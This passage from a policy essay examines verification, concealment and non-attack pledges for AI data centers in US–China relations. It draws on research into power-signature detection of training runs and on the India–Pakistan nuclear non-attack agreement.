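Burying a campus hides the chips and often their number, but the owner still has to bring in electricity and get rid of heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes how hard it is to hide the massive chillers that large data centers need. A rival might therefore find the site without learning how many chips it holds. The power supply sets an upper limit on that number. A campus with a 500-megawatt grid connection cannot run a gigawatt of chips unless it also generates its own power, though a suspicious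 rival might assume that it does.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers more extreme concealment. It finds that a state could probably train models under water on 100,000 H100-equivalents, at great expense and with long delays. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction but a much smaller chance of finding the completed site. Underground data centers may be easier to find once they are running, but their builders can more easily disguise the digging. An underwater data center of that size would make sense only if the operator's main aim was concealment, so a rival that discovered one would have good reason for alarm.

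### Can anyone confirm what a data center is doing?

The owner could let inspectors in, but they might learn too much. In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and are closely intertwined. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

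They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to recognize, for example by running it on distinctive hardware or isolated networks. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos and kept the launchers above ground. The silos that protected the missiles also made it easy for outsiders to tell the two apart.

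If armed forces ran their AI on separate sites, a rival could be more confident that the largest commercial campuses did not guide weapons, which would remove the best reason for a preemptive attack on them. The rival would also know which sites to attack in a war, so the military sites would need good protection. Separation would do much less to discourage a preventive attack, because a rival that fears being overtaken also worries about commercial training runs. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel could work only if being first to AGI would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. If it would not, the case for preventive attack is already weak.

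Other researchers are trying to escape the dead zone by answering narrow questions without exposing everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could report enough about a job for a data center that both sides trust to rerun part of it. That data center would announce only whether the results matched. It is hard to find a data center both sides trust, because the code and weights might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

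*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data center, to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. The devices would record a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. An auditor could later demand some of the original data, and a secure facility would check that it matched the hash and complied with the rules. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

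The chips could also certify what they had done. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if certified jobs accounted for nearly all the significant work at a data center, its owner could show that no large forbidden job had run there. Inspectors would still have to look for chips outside the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that officials check a data center's design, as they do in nuclear inspections, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips.

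### What power meters can verify

A verifier can use a power meter without trusting the owner's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's power supply. In conventional training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. That rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, and the team tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. From five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

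The best disguise the team found hid a training run from a full day of monitoring 13 percent of the time, but in small-scale tests it required 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, so a verifier who repeated it every day at 99 sites would get about 36 false alarms a year. Some could come from honest operators testing a finished model in bulk, which can produce a similar rhythm. The method might also miss training that does not proceed in lockstep, which developers are increasingly able to do. No one has yet tried it on a real data center with many chips.

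A data center's total power use gives only a loose upper bound on how much hidden work it could be doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy a chip needs per calculation varies so much that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster number format.) Much stricter rules, including repeating the declared work under observed conditions, reduced this to about 6 percent.

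A sensor next to each chip can better recognize the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing to one Nvidia H200 and trained a program on permitted work so that it would flag anything different. The program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 individually monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine the readings.

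The method also requires physical access and an honest baseline. When the baseline left out idle periods, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But if the operator ran training while inspectors recorded the baseline, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

### Do public databases matter to states with satellites?

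Public databases probably add little to what American or Chinese military planners know about the location of large campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Epoch buys many of its images from companies that also sell to others. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a private model that also relies on satellite images. Iran did not need an official announcement to publish a map of Stargate UAE. Poorer states and armed groups benefit more, because a database saves them the work of searching.

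The major powers benefit from a public database mainly because everyone can see the same figures. A government can make or answer an accusation of secret construction without revealing how good its own satellites are. Allies, legislators and journalists can also challenge alarming claims. In the 1970s, few people outside the American government could check its estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, which turned out to be far too high.

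This benefit is currently lopsided because most of the sites in Epoch's database are American, so Beijing can learn more from it about American construction than Washington can learn about China's. Epoch is adding more foreign sites and already accepts smaller ones abroad than in the United States. Better coverage of China would help American analysts tell a commercial building boom from a secret project, but even a complete list of Chinese data centers would not show which one was training the next model.

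## Which agreements and assurances would reduce the incentive to attack?

Agreements and assurances can reduce a government's uncertainty about what its rival intends to do, which remains even when it knows where all the rival's data centers are. A promise not to attack helps with the fear of being struck first, but the fear of being overtaken is harder to relieve.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

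Michael Mazarr of RAND tries to address both fears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere.
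3. It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
4. It would make its AI industry, and society in general, more resilient. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

The promise and the resilience mainly reduce the fear of being struck first. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a basis for further steps.

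Investment reduces the fear of being overtaken, but only for the country that invests. Mazarr expects Beijing to be reassured mainly by the pace of change. On this view, superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, reach some fields well before others and take years to produce many of its practical advantages, so no single moment will let one country dominate the rest. Robert Powell's finding that slow shifts in power leave time to bargain supports this reasoning. Mazarr adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. If a sudden advance changed their minds, the proposal would offer them little except a promise they had never fully trusted.

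Two parts of the proposal also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but also to conceal parts of its own AI infrastructure. If both countries followed this advice, the concealment would leave each knowing less about the other.

### Could a dominant country promise restraint?

Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which AI gives the United States enough power to threaten its rivals' survival. They call using that power "trampling" and ask how the United States could convince rivals beforehand that it would not trample them.

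Let *V* be what an aggressive American government would gain by trampling a rival, and *m* the loss it accepts to reassure that rival. If it loses *m* whatever it does later, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and restraint is worth −*m*. Trampling is still better by *V*, so an aggressive government would accept the loss, wait until it was strong enough and then trample its rival. If it loses *m* only when it breaks its promise, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and restraint is worth 0. Even an aggressive government will then keep the promise if *m* is at least as large as *V*, so the rival does not need to know which kind of government it faces.

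A penalty that large is hard to find. A president who broke a public promise would lose some reputation, but American voters might not object if the promise was to an adversary, and a dominant country would care less about foreign opinion. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, though they consider the last three speculative.

| Measure | What would make it credible | Main weakness |
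|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Contact over many years, so that rivals notice if American aims change | Talk is cheap |
| AI systems that respect other countries' sovereignty | Proof that the systems obey and that nobody has altered them | Developers cannot yet make AI obey reliably |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Laws that force a president to consult Congress beforehand | Presidents have often found ways around such laws |
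| AI chips held abroad as a deposit | A host country able to seize or destroy them if the United States breaks its word | A large enough deposit may be politically impossible |
| Weapons that work only in response to an attack | Inspections of the weapons, and few other weapons in the arsenal | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic loss of important assets after a first strike | A trigger that neither side can manipulate | A false alarm could be disastrous |

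Laws on the use of force would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-enabled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could be over in hours and involve no troops. Special rules for such weapons could also lead rivals to think the weapons were nearly ready.

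Under the deposit of chips, the measure most closely related to data centers, the United States would keep many chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. Unless the deposit was very large, losing it would hardly matter, because at the recent growth rate a country that lost a tenth of its compute would replace it in about a month. Others could also attack the chips, and Brookings points out that an agreement with a host country cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety.

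Patell and Guest conclude that a rival certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power would be difficult to reassure, though a combination of policies and technical breakthroughs might succeed. They are more hopeful about a rival with realistic doubts. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if it can, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined danger is 10 percent, above the 7 percent threshold in the first example of preventive attack. If American restraint lowers the last estimate to 25 percent, the danger falls to about 6 percent and China does not attack. But if China were certain that AI could provide such power and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to bring the last estimate below 7 percent.

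### A pledge not to attack data centers

Mazarr's first step, a formal promise not to attack, would be simpler to negotiate than most of these measures. In the earlier model of preemption, a state lost 60 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so it would attack if it thought its rival was more than 60 percent likely to do so. If a state that broke its promise lost another 10 units in allies and trade, the threshold would rise to 70 percent. Each side would also have a little less reason to expect an attack.

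The same penalty does less to discourage a preventive attack. It raises the attacker's losses from 20 to 30 units and the threshold for attacking from 7 to 10 percent, so a government that put the danger at 15 percent would still attack. A state that was falling behind might also refuse to sign, because it would be giving up a way to stop its rival. A pledge that covered sabotage would be incompatible with MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain rivals.

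India and Pakistan signed a pledge of this kind for nuclear sites on December 31, 1988, and it took effect on January 27, 1991, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Neither country may carry out, encourage or take part in any action intended to damage the other's nuclear installations. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* explains that each country must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every January 1, but need not disclose much about what happens there. The agreement has no compliance measures, and each country has doubted that the other's list is complete.

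In January 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive time, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The exchanges therefore continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, and the air strikes of 2019. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites in any of these crises.

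A more severe test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones. Social media users claimed that India had hit nuclear installations at Kirana Hills in Pakistan. Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reports that an Indian air marshal denied this and that the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak. India had already said it would suspend a treaty on sharing river water, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. The two countries still exchanged their lists of nuclear installations the following January.

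The pledge may explain only part of this record. The prospect of retaliation had already helped keep India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the early 1980s. By October 1990, three months before the pledge took effect, the American president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so India had probably lost its chance to prevent a Pakistani bomb. The case is good evidence that enemies can keep a pledge that suits them both, but it gives little reason to think a state would keep one while its rival was pulling ahead.

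The United States and China could pledge not to attack each other's data centers and exchange lists of every campus above, say, 100 megawatts, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear facilities under a 1988 agreement. Each could check the other's list against satellite images and ask about anything missing, and neither would reveal much that the other did not know. But attacking a data center does not risk spreading radioactive material, so an attacker would have less reason to hold back. A victim of covert sabotage might also never learn who had broken the pledge. India has repeatedly offered to extend its agreement with Pakistan to civilian and economic targets, which would presumably include data centers, but Pakistan has always refused.

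### When the law of war permits an attack

A pledge would add to the protection that civilian data centers already have under the law of war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center becomes a lawful target if its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The particular site has to serve the army, so a cloud company's contract with an army is not enough. Past training of a military AI system at the site is not enough either. In case of doubt, commanders must presume that the site is civilian. Even when a data center is a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions and not cause excessive civilian harm.

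These rules apply once a war has begun. The United Nations Charter governs whether a country may start one. It forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Most lawyers do not think self-defense covers a danger that may be years away, so a preventive attack on a training run would probably be illegal.

A data center that serves both an army and a hospital can become a lawful target as a whole. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker who cannot hit one part of a target without damaging the rest need not weigh the damage to the civilian part, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, for example if the hospital loses critical services, but not the inconvenience of losing access to a banking app.

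A pledge not to attack data centers is hard to word because military and civilian users share them. A pledge that covered every data center would protect computers that guide the enemy's weapons, and few commanders would respect it in a war. If the pledge excluded military sites, each government would decide for itself which sites were military, and outsiders can rarely see whose data a building holds. Iran said the Bahrain site supported American forces, and Russia said the data centers it attacked were used by Ukraine's armed forces. A law scholar told The Intercept (2026) that any data center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract was a lawful target. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold that contract, and they also serve millions of civilian customers.

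Governments could strengthen a pledge by keeping military computing separate. South Korea has a dedicated data center for defense documents, and Amazon makes self-contained, movable data centers for the Pentagon. This separation would help much more against preemption than against preventive attack, as would the separate military sites that Vaynman and Volpe propose.

### What the United States and China have agreed

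Neither the United States nor China has publicly promised not to attack the other's data centers. Their talks on AI have mainly concerned accidents, misuse and human control of weapons.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 in an attempt to start regular talks on AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CNAS notes that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a new channel.

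During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers both in one paragraph. It also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House's paragraph, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments expected the next exchange by November, but public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

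After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

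If an American data center campus suddenly failed, Washington could use the incident channel to ask Beijing about it before deciding that it was sabotage. The channel only helps if the other side answers, though, and China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Human control would reduce the risk that an AI system starts a war by mistake, but it would not stop a deliberate preventive attack, since people have ordered every such attack so far.

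The talks do little to reduce the fear of being overtaken. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to discuss narrow technical risks and leave out export controls and access to American models. That may be the best way to make progress on accidents, but the excluded subjects strongly affect how far China falls behind. In the interview where he described the agreement on human control, Treasury Secretary Bessent also said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead, and defended tighter limits on China's access to chips.

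### Sharing control or benefits

An agreement could relieve the fear of being overtaken by stopping anyone from getting far ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research leading toward superintelligence. Countries could keep using current AI systems. Because the two powers do not trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips and verify how they were used. Such an agreement would remove much of the reason for a preventive attack while it lasted, but the country in the lead would give up the most by signing.

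The powers could also develop AI together. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it feared being outvoted in an authority where it had no veto. A joint AI project would raise similar disputes over who gives up an advantage first and who decides when the partners disagree. It would also require private companies to share their most valuable secrets with a foreign government.

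A leading country could instead keep control but promise its rivals a share of the benefits, such as cheap access to its models. Suppose this would cut China's loss from American dominance from 1,000 units to 400. A preventive attack would then be worthwhile only if China put the probability of American dominance above 17 percent, instead of 7 percent. But if China thought the promise had only a 50 percent chance of lasting, its expected loss would be 700 units and the threshold would be just under 10 percent, about the same as with a pledge not to attack.

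The offer is more convincing if the leader cannot take it back. A company can cut off remote access to a model within minutes, but it cannot recall chips or a copy of the model's weights once they are in China. Washington is least willing to hand over chips and weights, since China could use them to build weapons or catch up. The CNAS paper, for example, recommends preventing American technology from helping Chinese AI development.

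The two governments' public positions are also far apart. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote technology sharing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, suspects that Beijing cares more about creating the institution than about sharing technology. The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, although a State Department official has said that coordinating on "real-world harms" could be useful (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

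Even if Washington offered China access to AI models in American data centers, China might refuse. Chinese hospitals, factories and banks that relied on the models could lose them in any serious dispute. The more useful the models were, the more power Washington would have over China, which is part of what Beijing fears about being overtaken.
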